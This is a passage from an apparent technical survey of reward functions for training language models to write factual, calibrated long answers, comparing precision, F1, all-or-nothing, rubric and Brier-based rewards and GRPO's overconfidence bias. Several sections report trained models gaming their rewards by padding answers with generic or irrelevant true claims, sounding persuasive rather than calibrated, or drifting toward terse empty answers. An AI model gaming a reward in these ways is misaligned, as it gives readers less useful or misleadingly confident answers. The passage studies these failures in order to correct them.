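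Asking several questions about each text would cover more of it. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a long text by the share of listed questions that a reader model can answer correctly from it. This reward marks answers only as right or wrong. If the reader picks the most likely answer, a text that makes Uppsala 51% likely gets the same reward as one that makes it 99% likely. A designer could combine the two methods by applying the log score to every question, but this would require more computation from the surrogate.

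*Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces SelfReflect, a metric that doesn't require choosing questions. It tests whether a text summarizes the range of answers a model would give. It hides one word at a time in a new answer from the model, and a judge model predicts the word twice, once from the summary and once from 50 sampled answers. The closer the two predictions, the better the summary. This covers every detail the model tends to mention, but it measures agreement with the model's own answers, not with the facts, so a model that is consistently wrong can score perfectly.

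Kirchhof and colleagues found that even advanced reasoning models struggled to describe their own uncertainty directly. Sampling several answers and summarizing them worked much better. Band and colleagues' supervised stage uses the same approach, which may explain why it accounts for so much of the improvement they report.

### Whose reading the reward uses

People often disagree about what a hedge means. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in British intelligence reports. They split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, and some contradicted their earlier rankings.

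In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000. Some raters were careless. For example, some gave full confidence to a refusal to answer. But the filter also dropped ratings more than one standard deviation from the average of reliable raters, so it probably removed some honest disagreement.

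Language models add biases of their own. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions such as "possible". The models ranked the expressions much as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models versus 37% for people. If a surrogate interprets "possible" as about 51%, the model it trains will use the word for claims with even odds, and many people will take those claims to be less likely than the model's estimate.

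What a surrogate learned in training can also affect how it interprets a hedge. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, found that 7 of 10 models interpreted hedges much as people do, but that the models' interpretations depended far more than people's on whether the statement was true. If the surrogate learned in training that Brandt attended Uppsala, it may give Uppsala a high probability even when the text says "possibly Uppsala". The reward then gives the model less incentive to choose its hedges carefully. This is a particular risk in Band and colleagues' method, because the part of their surrogate that assigns probabilities began as a copy of the model it was scoring.

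Their human evaluation doesn't rule out such problems. They removed five of the 15 annotators for agreeing too little with Claude, which may have favoured people who interpret text as Claude does. Even then, the correlation between human and Claude confidence in the trained model's paragraphs was only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between annotators in a small overlapping sample. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary hedging words.

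A model trained on human ratings might do better. Tao and colleagues built a small one with a typical error of about 7 points out of 100 on the sentences that passed their filter, compared with 13.5 for GPT-5. It processed a whole benchmark in about a second, fast enough for use during training.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) give better evidence that training with a simulated reader can help real readers. Their simulated listener decides whether to accept an answer from how the text sounds. Telling it to ignore its own knowledge didn't work well, so they also removed the answer from the text. They then used DPO to train models to prefer texts that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In a test with five people and just under 80 answers per model, training Mistral-7B this way cut the wrong answers people accepted from 32 to 17, while the right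 answers they accepted fell only from 31 to 30.

The trained model hedged more, but it also learned to sound authoritative and add details when it was right. After correctly dating the attack on Pearl Harbor to December, it added "Duh." Such cues help readers only if answers containing them are more likely to be correct. On unfamiliar subjects, a model could still sound authoritative even though its judgment is unreliable.

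*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trains a model to explain which image people would prefer. Part of the reward is the probability the listener assigns to the correct image minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. As with the straight-line score for stated confidence, a model that is only 70% sure still maximises its expected reward by convincing the listener completely, so the reward favours persuasion over calibration.

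Readers can interpret a word accurately on average while individually misjudging the claim's probability. Petridis and colleagues note that some people read "possible" as near zero and others as near 50%. Suppose half of readers take it to mean 5% and half 55%. The average is 30%, which seems right for a claim with p = 0.3. But scoring each reader's forecast separately gives an average log score of −0.84, compared with −0.61 if the text had said "30%". A surrogate that gives only the average reading misses this loss in score, whereas a varied panel of surrogates would push the model toward numbers or less ambiguous words.

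*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents each hedge as a distribution that records the average reading and how closely readers agree. The system adjusts the confidence of a finished answer, finds hedges with a similar distribution and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. It doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it improved calibration by up to 58% on familiar kinds of questions, although the readings came from language models instead of people. The paper also proposes a measure of how much the truth would surprise readers. This measure would make a poor reward because it shrinks toward zero as readers agree less, so a model could lower it by choosing the most ambiguous words available.

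## Weighing precision against the number of correct details

Most rewards for long factual answers ignore any confidence the model expresses. They combine the total number of claims (T) and the number the checker finds supported (S) into one score. The formula determines how likely a doubtful claim has to be before including it raises the expected score.

### When one more claim pays

Suppose an answer has T claims and the model could add one more, which has probability p of being true. The model doesn't have the labels, so in these calculations S is the expected number of supported claims.

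When the reward is the sum of z − e over the claims, as it is for Liu and Wang, with e = 0.6, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its p is above e, regardless of what else the answer contains.

If the reward is precision, whether adding a claim helps depends on the rest of the answer. Suppose an answer has T claims, of which S are expected to be correct. Adding a claim with probability p of being correct changes the expected score from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher only if the new claim is more likely to be correct than the average existing claim. Dropping the least certain claim always raises expected precision, so the answer with the highest expected score contains only the claim most likely to be correct.

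Many rewards use S/(1 + T) instead, to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also lowers the threshold to S/(1 + T). As Amatya and colleagues point out, the formula equals precision multiplied by T/(1 + T), so of two answers with equal precision, the longer one earns more. The effect fades as answers get longer, because the factor is 0.5 for one claim and 0.95 for twenty.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of relevant facts that the answer contains. Nobody has a complete list of the facts about a minor botanist, for example, so evaluators choose a target number of details, K, and define recall as S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where S is the number of correct claims. Below the target, F1 simplifies to 2S/(T + K), where T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim with probability p of being correct then raises expected F1 if p is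 above S/(T + K), which is half the current F1. F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 0.5.

Once an answer reaches the target of K supported claims, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score. Suppose K is 20. When an answer has 19 supported claims out of 24, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability p of being supported is above 0.43. When it has 20 out of 25, p must be above 0.80.

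An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 point if no claim is false and 0 otherwise. If the claims are independent, each new one multiplies the expected reward by p, the probability that the new claim is true. Since p is at most 1, adding a claim can't raise the expected reward.

For Hedda Brandt's biography, adding the five candidate claims in order, from safest to least certain, gives these expected rewards:

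| Claims included | Sum of z − 0.6 | Precision | S/(1 + T) | F1 with K = 5 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Profession | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| + country of birth | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| + university | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| + year of first book | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| + exact date of birth | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
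| **Best number of claims** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The answer that maximizes F1 includes the year of the first book, which is no more likely to be right than wrong. If K were 50 instead of 5, it would also include the date of birth, because the F1 threshold would be only 0.06. An all-or-nothing reward is highest for an empty answer.

### Adding terms for detail and relevance

The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has three terms:

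S/(1 + T) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · W.

The second term rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third term, W is 1 if a language model rates the answer higher than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance.

If 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, the first term alone sets the inclusion threshold at 0.86. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.77, and a weight of 0.01 lowers it to 0.85.

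The reward includes a relevance term because the precision and detail terms don't measure whether a fact answers the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Both precision and detail were high. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison is worth about as much as avoiding two and a half false claims in the 20-claim answer.

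The paper reports results, averaged over six sets of prompts, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with several combinations of weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
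| + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose, even though the precision term should have made answers much shorter, since S/(1 + T) is almost the same as S/T for long answers. The threshold calculation assumes a fixed list of candidate claims, but a model can also generate new ones, and adding a claim that is almost certainly true raises any of these ratios. The falling win rate suggests that many of the new claims were safe because they were general or irrelevant. Adding the detail term made this worse, and the paper found that the model had inflated both precision and detail with general statements.

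The second change is puzzlingly large. At a weight of 0.01, the detail term adds only 5–8% to what the model gains from including a certainly true claim, yet the answers had eight more supported claims on average. There was only one run for each reward, so some of the difference could be chance.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss of precision. With this term, the detail weight worked roughly as intended. Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones, so 71% of the additional claims were supported. But the win rate fell below 50% again, probably because the model was padding its answers again.

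The paper's main model uses no detail term (λ = 0, μ = 0.1). In one sample about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model named the wrong founder and invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left out both and added the hospital's street address.

### All-or-nothing, and what keeps it from falling silent

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. This verifier reads the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims, which made scoring two to four times as fast as with a VeriScore reward.

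The main argument against partial credit is that it encourages padding. When the reward rises with precision, a model gains from every trivial truth it adds. Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding one doesn't raise the answer's score, because the score can't go above 1.

Training Qwen3-8B with the VeriScore reward cut the share of unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, and training it with Binary RAR cut the share to 37.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares the overall quality of answers, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with VeriScore but only to 53.9% with Binary RAR. A model trained with a third reward, based on the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, drifted toward correct but less relevant statements. The problem therefore seems to come more from partial credit than from requiring claims to be supported.

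The most striking result is for biographies, where the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

Why didn't it stop answering? Chen and colleagues credit the penalty for drifting away from the original model, and an experiment supports them. With the penalty's weight at 0.001, the model collected reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. At 0.003 it stayed informative. (The right weight seems to vary between models, since their main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001 without this trouble.)

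In theory, though, the penalty looks too weak. Suppose the original model would give a one-sentence biography one time in a million. Always giving that answer would incur a penalty of 0.003 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.04 points, but for Brandt it would raise the expected reward from 0.06 to 0.98. A model trained long enough to find the best strategy should therefore become terse anyway.

Two other features of the method probably help. Chen and colleagues stopped training if any of their general tests fell by more than 10%, so the model may never have reached the best strategy. The verifier also checks only for contradictions, which are rare. If no retrieved passage mentions Brandt's book on mosses, the model can describe the book without penalty, even if the description is false. This leniency helps preserve long answers, but it also leaves invented details about obscure subjects unpenalized.

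Results on short questions give direct evidence that training stopped early. Binary RAR gives "I don't know" 1 point, the same as a correct answer, so answering can't score higher than declining. The trained model still answered 45% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and got 60% of those answers wrong. The reward gave it no reason to answer, so the training procedure explains why it didn't decline more often. Other groups have since rerun both this method and the three-term reward, with mixed results.

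### Checking the answer against a list

Counting supported claims treats every fact as equally useful. Several methods instead compare the answer with a list of what it should contain, so omissions lower the reward and true but irrelevant claims add little to it.

Li and colleagues build the list from the model's own knowledge. They take the eight answers they sampled for each question, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. During training, a verifier marks each item on this checklist as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward, called KLCF, is a weighted average of three scores:

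- recall, the share of the checklist that the answer gets right
- checklist precision, the share of the items it addresses that it gets right
- truthfulness, the average score that their small truthfulness model gives to the answer's claims.

Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

Unlike a fixed K, the checklist never requires a fact that the model has no chance of producing, but it does contain some lucky guesses. If one of the eight answers gave the right year for Brandt's first book, the year goes on the list, and the recall score rewards the model for stating something it gets right one time in eight. Recall counts contradicted and missing items the same, so a wrong guess doesn't lower it, and only the other two scores discourage wrong guesses.

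Li and colleagues varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows results at K = 32 on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the win rate on LongFact, another question set.

| Weights: recall / checklist precision / truthfulness | Recall | Precision | F1 | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95% |
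| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 0.545 | 96% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 95% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 49% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 37% |

Truthfulness is an average over claims, so by itself it works like precision. As expected, precision is highest in the last row, and recall has almost halved. Giving recall just a quarter of the weight restores the lost coverage. The high win rates are less impressive than they look, because the comparison is with a base model that wasn't trained as an assistant.

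A simpler alternative does nearly as well as KLCF. Li and colleagues started from a model that already had such training and combined a FActScore precision reward with a reward for the number of claims. Recall rose from 0.503 to 0.616 and precision from 0.532 to 0.568, compared with 0.663 and 0.597 for KLCF. The checklist helps, but much of the gain comes from rewarding quantity in some form.

*From Refuse to Richness* scores answers against a rubric of required and optional points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a rubric, and a third model merges the drafts. An answer earns 0.8 for covering every required point, or partial credit for covering some of them. Optional points can add at most 0.2 more, and they count only if the answer covers all the required ones.

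The paper combines this coverage score, C, with its all-or-nothing grounding score, G, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support. A simple version is 0.5G + 0.5C. If Brandt's five candidate claims were the five required points, an empty answer would earn 0.50, her profession alone 0.57, and her profession and country of birth 0.59. Adding a third claim would lower the total to 0.52, so the highest-scoring biography has two claims.

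The paper compared five rewards on two small models. "Proxy" adds a log-detail term and a relevance comparison to G. The last combination is 0.5G + 0.4C, plus 0.1 if the answer wins a relevance comparison. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence. The writing column is the win rate on creative-writing prompts, which were not used in training.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: grounding / coverage / claims / writing | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: grounding / coverage / claims / writing |
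|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.21 / 0.46 / 16.0 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.36 / 19.4 / 0.05 |
| Grounding only | 0.41 / 0.33 / 11.7 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.16 / 8.6 / 0.02 |
| Proxy | 0.31 / 0.42 / 19.9 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.22 / 8.9 / 0.02 |
| Grounding + rubric | 0.26 / 0.48 / 23.0 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 17.3 / 0.03 |
| Grounding + rubric + relevance | 0.27 / 0.50 / 24.9 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.46 / 17.8 / 0.06 |
| Rubric only | 0.10 / 0.55 / 36.0 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.53 / 34.5 / 0.06 |

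Training on grounding alone reduced coverage on both models, and would probably have reduced it further without a fixed penalty for very short answers. The researchers added the penalty because the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs. Training on the rubric alone had the opposite effect, more than doubling the number of claims in Qwen's answers and leaving only a tenth of the answers fully supported.

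The paper's preferred reward is the three-part one, the only one that improved grounding, coverage and the writing win rate over the untrained version of both models. For someone who cares mainly about facts, the DeepSeek results make a good case for the two-part version. The DeepSeek model trained with it was almost as well grounded as the one trained for grounding alone (0.50 against 0.51) and covered nearly three times as much of the rubric, so it didn't have to leave out the main points to avoid errors.

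These averages mix questions that come with a source document and questions that don't. When a model writes biographies from memory, the case closest to Brandt's, a rubric can specify what to mention but doesn't supply the facts. More than 99% of the trained Qwen model's answers on this task contained at least one unsupported sentence, whichever reward it was trained with.

Video captioning is a cleaner test of precision and recall because the model is given the evidence. In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) split each caption into claims, use a vision model to check them against the video, and match the supported claims to a reference caption written by Gemini 3.0 Pro. Their reward, CuRe, weights precision at 0.7 and recall at 0.3, and an empty caption gets a precision of 0.

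Details that are true but absent from the reference earn half credit, so once the precision score passes 0.5, adding another such detail lowers it, even if the detail is certainly true. Extra details can still raise recall, but the number that count is capped at the number of reference claims the caption missed. Without that cap, the captioner inflated its recall with correct but redundant details.

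Gao and colleagues tested the parts separately on DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference description.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| CuRe precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| CuRe recall only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Both | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The middle rows show the usual trade-off, but in the last row, training on both scores gave higher precision than training on precision alone. This is possibly because DREAM-1K measures precision against its own reference, so a captioner that learns to describe the main events gains on both measures. If so, choosing the right details would remove some of the apparent conflict between precision and detail.

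### A precision-dominant reward in customer support

Stoianov and colleagues draw their list from the replies of human support operators, keeping only the claims that their agent could have verified. They measure coverage as the share of these claims that the agent's answer reproduces, and precision as the share of the agent's claims that its retrieved evidence supports.

They first compared simple rewards. A judge model flagged hallucinations in 24.8% of the agent's text answers after training on precision alone and in 76.7% after training on coverage alone. But the coverage-trained agent addressed what the customer wanted in 86.8% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the precision-trained one. The agent trained on the F1 of precision and coverage had hallucinations flagged in 32.5% of its text answers and addressed what the customer wanted in 68.3% of cases.

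F1 has a defect here. If an answer covers none of the operator's claims, F1 is 0 however accurate the answer is, so a grounded reply that takes a different approach earns no more than an invented one. Stoianov and colleagues replaced it with

precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage),

which gives a fully grounded answer at least 0.3. The new formula also demands more certainty. Take an answer with four of its five claims supported that covers two of four operator claims. Adding a claim that would cover a third one pays under F1 when p is above 0.20, and under the new formula when p is above 0.34.

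With the rest of the reward unchanged, the switch lowered the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3%. The share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need rose slightly, from 59.1% to 60.5%, and the share it answered in text fell slightly, from 79.8% to 78.2%. Before the switch, adding a penalty for breaking the service rules had lowered the hallucination rate by more, from 26.7% to 17.2%.

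### Who sets the exchange rate

With an inclusion threshold of t, one false claim cancels t/(1 − t) true ones. Under a plain count of correct details, a false claim cancels none. Under F1, it cancels at most one until the answer reaches its target, and under an all-or-nothing reward, no number of true claims makes up for it.

With precision or S/(1 + T), the number of correct details that one error cancels depends on how hard the question is. On LongFact, the main model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* averages 37.2 supported claims out of about 47, so adding a claim raises the reward when p is above roughly 0.78. On biographies, it averages 14.8 out of about 31, and the threshold is roughly 0.46. One error therefore cancels 3.5 correct details on LongFact but only 0.8 in a biography, so the penalty is lightest on questions where the model knows least. Someone with no other source on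 Hedda Brandt might prefer a doubtful biography to an empty one, but the lighter penalty follows from the formula, without anyone having judged what readers need.

A benchmark can also set the rate. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in answers to a set of questions, a practice that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* criticizes as partly arbitrary. A developer who tunes a reward for the best F1 adopts that K. In Li and colleagues' LongWiki results, F1 is highest when truthfulness gets half the weight, while precision is highest when it gets all the weight. *Only Say What You Know* justifies its cutoff for reliable reasoning steps on the grounds that some mistakes are worse than others, but picks the number by grid search, trying several values and keeping the best.

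Stoianov and colleagues relied more on people who know the work. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into checks, such as whether the agent had confused the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. They kept ten checks and gave each a penalty weight between 0.1 and 0.5. Replacing the general rule penalty with these checks cut hallucinations from 12.3% to 8.1% and raised the share of cases in which the agent addressed the customer's need from 60.5% to 70.5%. The developers had also decided in advance that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations could contain a critical error, and the rate in live use was 0.7%.

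That approach suits one company's referral program. A general-purpose model has to answer both trivia and medical questions, and even within medicine a single rate won't do. Suppose a true detail is worth b to the reader, a false one costs c and a missing one costs m. Including the detail pays when pb − (1 − p)c is greater than −m, or

p > (c − m)/(b + c).

For a trivia answer with b and c both at 1 and m at 0, the threshold is 0.5. For a drug dose, where an error might do 19 times as much harm as a correct figure does good, it is 0.95. For a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, a false alarm may lead only to a call to a pharmacist, while silence could do real harm. With b and c at 1 and m at 0.8, the threshold is 0.1. A single answer about a medicine might include claims that need each of these three thresholds.

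A threshold stated in the prompt, as in RLEC, would let the reader choose between caution and detail, but the same threshold would apply to every claim in the answer. Rubrics partly address this, because their required points penalize some omissions more than others. They could also give each point a second number, the penalty for getting it wrong. The rubrics in *From Refuse to Richness*, Li and colleagues' checklists and CuRe's reference claims have no such number, so they penalize a wrong dose no more than a wrong date.

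## Turning claim scores into training updates

A reward that favours the right answer on average can still train a model badly, because the training algorithm uses the scores of only a few rollouts, and those depend heavily on luck. Standard GRPO also adds a rollout's claim scores into one number and gives the same advantage to all the rollout's tokens (word fragments).

### How a small correction gets lost

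Suppose every biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true, and the model states a confidence of 1.0 for all of them. Stating 0.9 instead would lower the expected Brier loss from 0.10 to 0.09 per claim, a total gain of 0.2 per biography. But the number of true claims varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 1.3, more than six times the gain.

Liu and Wang tested a joint reward that gives each claim z + 1 − (c − z)², minus a constant. In the example, rollouts that state a confidence of 0.9 average 0.2 points more than rollouts that state 1.0, while scores within each kind vary by about 2.5 points. The gap between the averages would reach twice its standard error at about 1,300 rollouts of each kind. Real rollouts for one prompt share many claims, which reduces the noise, but Liu and Wang used only 4 to 16 rollouts per prompt.

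If two texts make the same claims with different confidences, luck affects both scores almost equally and mostly cancels out when they are compared. About seven such pairs therefore give the same certainty as the 1,300 rollouts of each kind.

Taking the count of true claims out of the reward wouldn't solve the problem. When the model states a confidence of 1.0, the calibration term 1 − (c − z)² equals z, so an overconfident model can raise its calibration score most easily by making more true claims. Liu and Wang observed this in training, where the calibration reward rose and fell with the factuality reward.

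### Adding or averaging the claim scores

A designer also has to choose whether to add or average the claim scores. The table shows the expected reward for Brandt's biography under three versions of a Brier reward, if the model states the true probability of each claim.

| Claims included | Mean of 1 − loss | Sum of 1 − loss | Sum of −loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| + country of birth | 0.95 | 1.89 | −0.11 |
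| + university | 0.89 | 2.68 | −0.32 |
| + year of first book | 0.86 | 3.43 | −0.57 |
| + exact date of birth | 0.85 | 4.27 | −0.73 |

The mean claim score is highest for a biography that gives only the subject's profession, so training on it encourages the model to drop the claims it is unsure of and keep the easy ones. Summing 1 − loss over the claims rewards length, because every extra claim adds to the total, however doubtful it is. Summing −loss instead makes an empty answer score best, because each uncertain claim lowers the total.

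Summing claim scores also adds noise when answers differ in length. In Liu and Wang's joint reward, with the constant at 0.6, a claim with p = 0.9 and an honest confidence earns 1.21 points on average, so one extra claim adds more than the 0.2 points gained by correcting all 20 confidences. Even a claim that is certain to be false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0, because the reward includes a constant bonus of 1.

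### Why GRPO's normalization favours overconfidence

Noise slows learning without biasing it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation biases models toward overconfidence.

Suppose two rollouts make the same claim, which has a 0.7 chance of being true. One states a confidence of 0.7 and the other states 0.9. The reward is the log score.

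| Label | Chance | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, undivided | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| False | 0.3 | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The log score discourages 0.9 because the loss when the claim is false is much larger than the gain when it is true. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain the same size. Training then reinforces 0.9, because it gains seven times in ten. The same happens with the Brier score, and the best strategy becomes stating 1 whenever p is above 0.5, as with the straight-line reward.

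In larger groups the sizes of the differences still count for something, but the bias remains. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a report c is roughly

p · (r₁(c) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀(c) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores for a true and a false claim, and μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation in each case. When reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the bias is small. Once most reports are above 0.5, scores vary more when the claim is false, so σ₀ is larger and the penalty for overconfidence shrinks. Reports then rise further, which widens the gap between σ₀ and σ₁.

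Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own chance of a yes. The GRPO model learned to state the highest available probability for every category above 0.5 and the lowest for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO, 0.036 without the division, and 0.038 with PPO, which doesn't normalize by group. All of these models were about equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

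They trained only with the log score, and every rollout for a prompt shared one outcome. Dividing by the group's standard deviation should do less harm with long answers, because one label has little effect on that standard deviation when a reward combines 20 claims, and because rollouts differ in what they claim. LoVeC, which averages its log score over the sentences of an answer, was well calibrated after GRPO training. The risk is greater for short answers and for prompts where the rollouts agree on nearly every claim. Removing the division has little downside in either case, although rewards with very large penalties then need some other limit on the size of updates.

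### CURE: confidence first, accuracy second

Liu and Wang respond to the noise by training confidence and accuracy at different times. Their method, CURE, is unrelated to the CuRe reward for video captions. The model first reasons about the question and gives each possible claim a numerical confidence, with an explanation. It then lists the claims in a form that lets a checker verify each one separately, with the confidence beside it. In one example they wrote to teach the format, about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, the model gives 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several.

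Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 such answers. VeriScore checks the claims, and a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, revises the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. A round of GRPO, which Liu and Wang call the feasibility stage, then rewards relevant answers, checkable claims, and a claim list that matches the reasoning. Without this stage, the model tends to produce claims such as "The series starts with the first three elements in the periodic table", which a checker can't assess because the claim doesn't identify the series.

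The second stage trains confidence. The model writes four rollouts for each prompt, and Liu and Wang take the one with the worst Brier score. The 70B model corrects that rollout's confidences and the reasoning behind them but leaves the claims unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the corrected version over the original. Because both versions make the same claims, the random variation that dominated the joint reward cancels out.

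These pairs have the same theoretical drawback as LoVeC's DPO pairs, because the correction moves each confidence toward the label instead of toward p.

The third stage returns to GRPO, with the factuality reward of z − 0.6 per claim. The advantage applies only to the tokens that state the claims. The confidence numbers and the reasoning about confidence receive no update of their own, although they can still shift because the whole model shares its parameters. A rollout that breaks the format, or scores too low for relevance or the other feasibility tests, gets −1 in total. (This penalty is mild beside the worst valid scores. A well-formed biography with 10 true claims out of 20 earns −2, so the model would do better by breaking the format.)

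Liu and Wang compared this sequence with joint training on FactBench, starting each time from the model that had finished the feasibility stage.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, 4 rollouts | 82.2% | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.608 |
| Joint reward, 8 rollouts | 83.2% | 0.165 | 0.181 | 0.612 |
| Joint reward, 16 rollouts | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.192 | 0.620 |
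| Joint reward, 16 rollouts, reweighted | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| GRPO on confidence alone | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| Preference pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Preference pairs, then factuality | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

Joint training raised accuracy almost as much as the full sequence but hardly improved AUROC. About 95% of the jointly trained model's stated confidences were above 0.9. As more claims came out true, the expected reward for stating high confidence on every claim rose. Giving extra weight to the rarer false claims made little difference, and quadrupling the number of rollouts helped only slightly.

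The sequence is clearly better at discrimination, but every joint version has a Brier score close to or better than the sequence's 0.195. If the Brier and accuracy figures cover the same claims, a model that stated 0.84 confidence in every claim would have a Brier score of 0.13, better than any row in the table.

Liu and Wang suggest that GRPO is a bottleneck, since it failed even when confidence was the only goal. That is probably too broad, because LoVeC's GRPO stage improved both calibration and ranking on sentences. The preference pairs also had the advantage of including corrected reasoning about doubt, which the 70B model had rewritten using the labels. The model in training could imitate these corrections instead of learning only from a score, as it did with GRPO.

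In the main tests, CURE's accuracy was 84.4% on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies. The three-term reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. On Qwen3-4B, CURE also raised FactBench accuracy from 53.2% to 80.4% and AUROC from 0.512 to 0.661.

The stages show where CURE's calibration on biographies got worse:

| Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
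|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Fine-tuning | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| + feasibility | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| + preference pairs | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| + factuality | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Calibration collapsed when the model began to write its confidences as numbers, and the preference pairs repaired most of the damage. (Part of the initial jump reflects the switch from word probabilities to stated numbers.)

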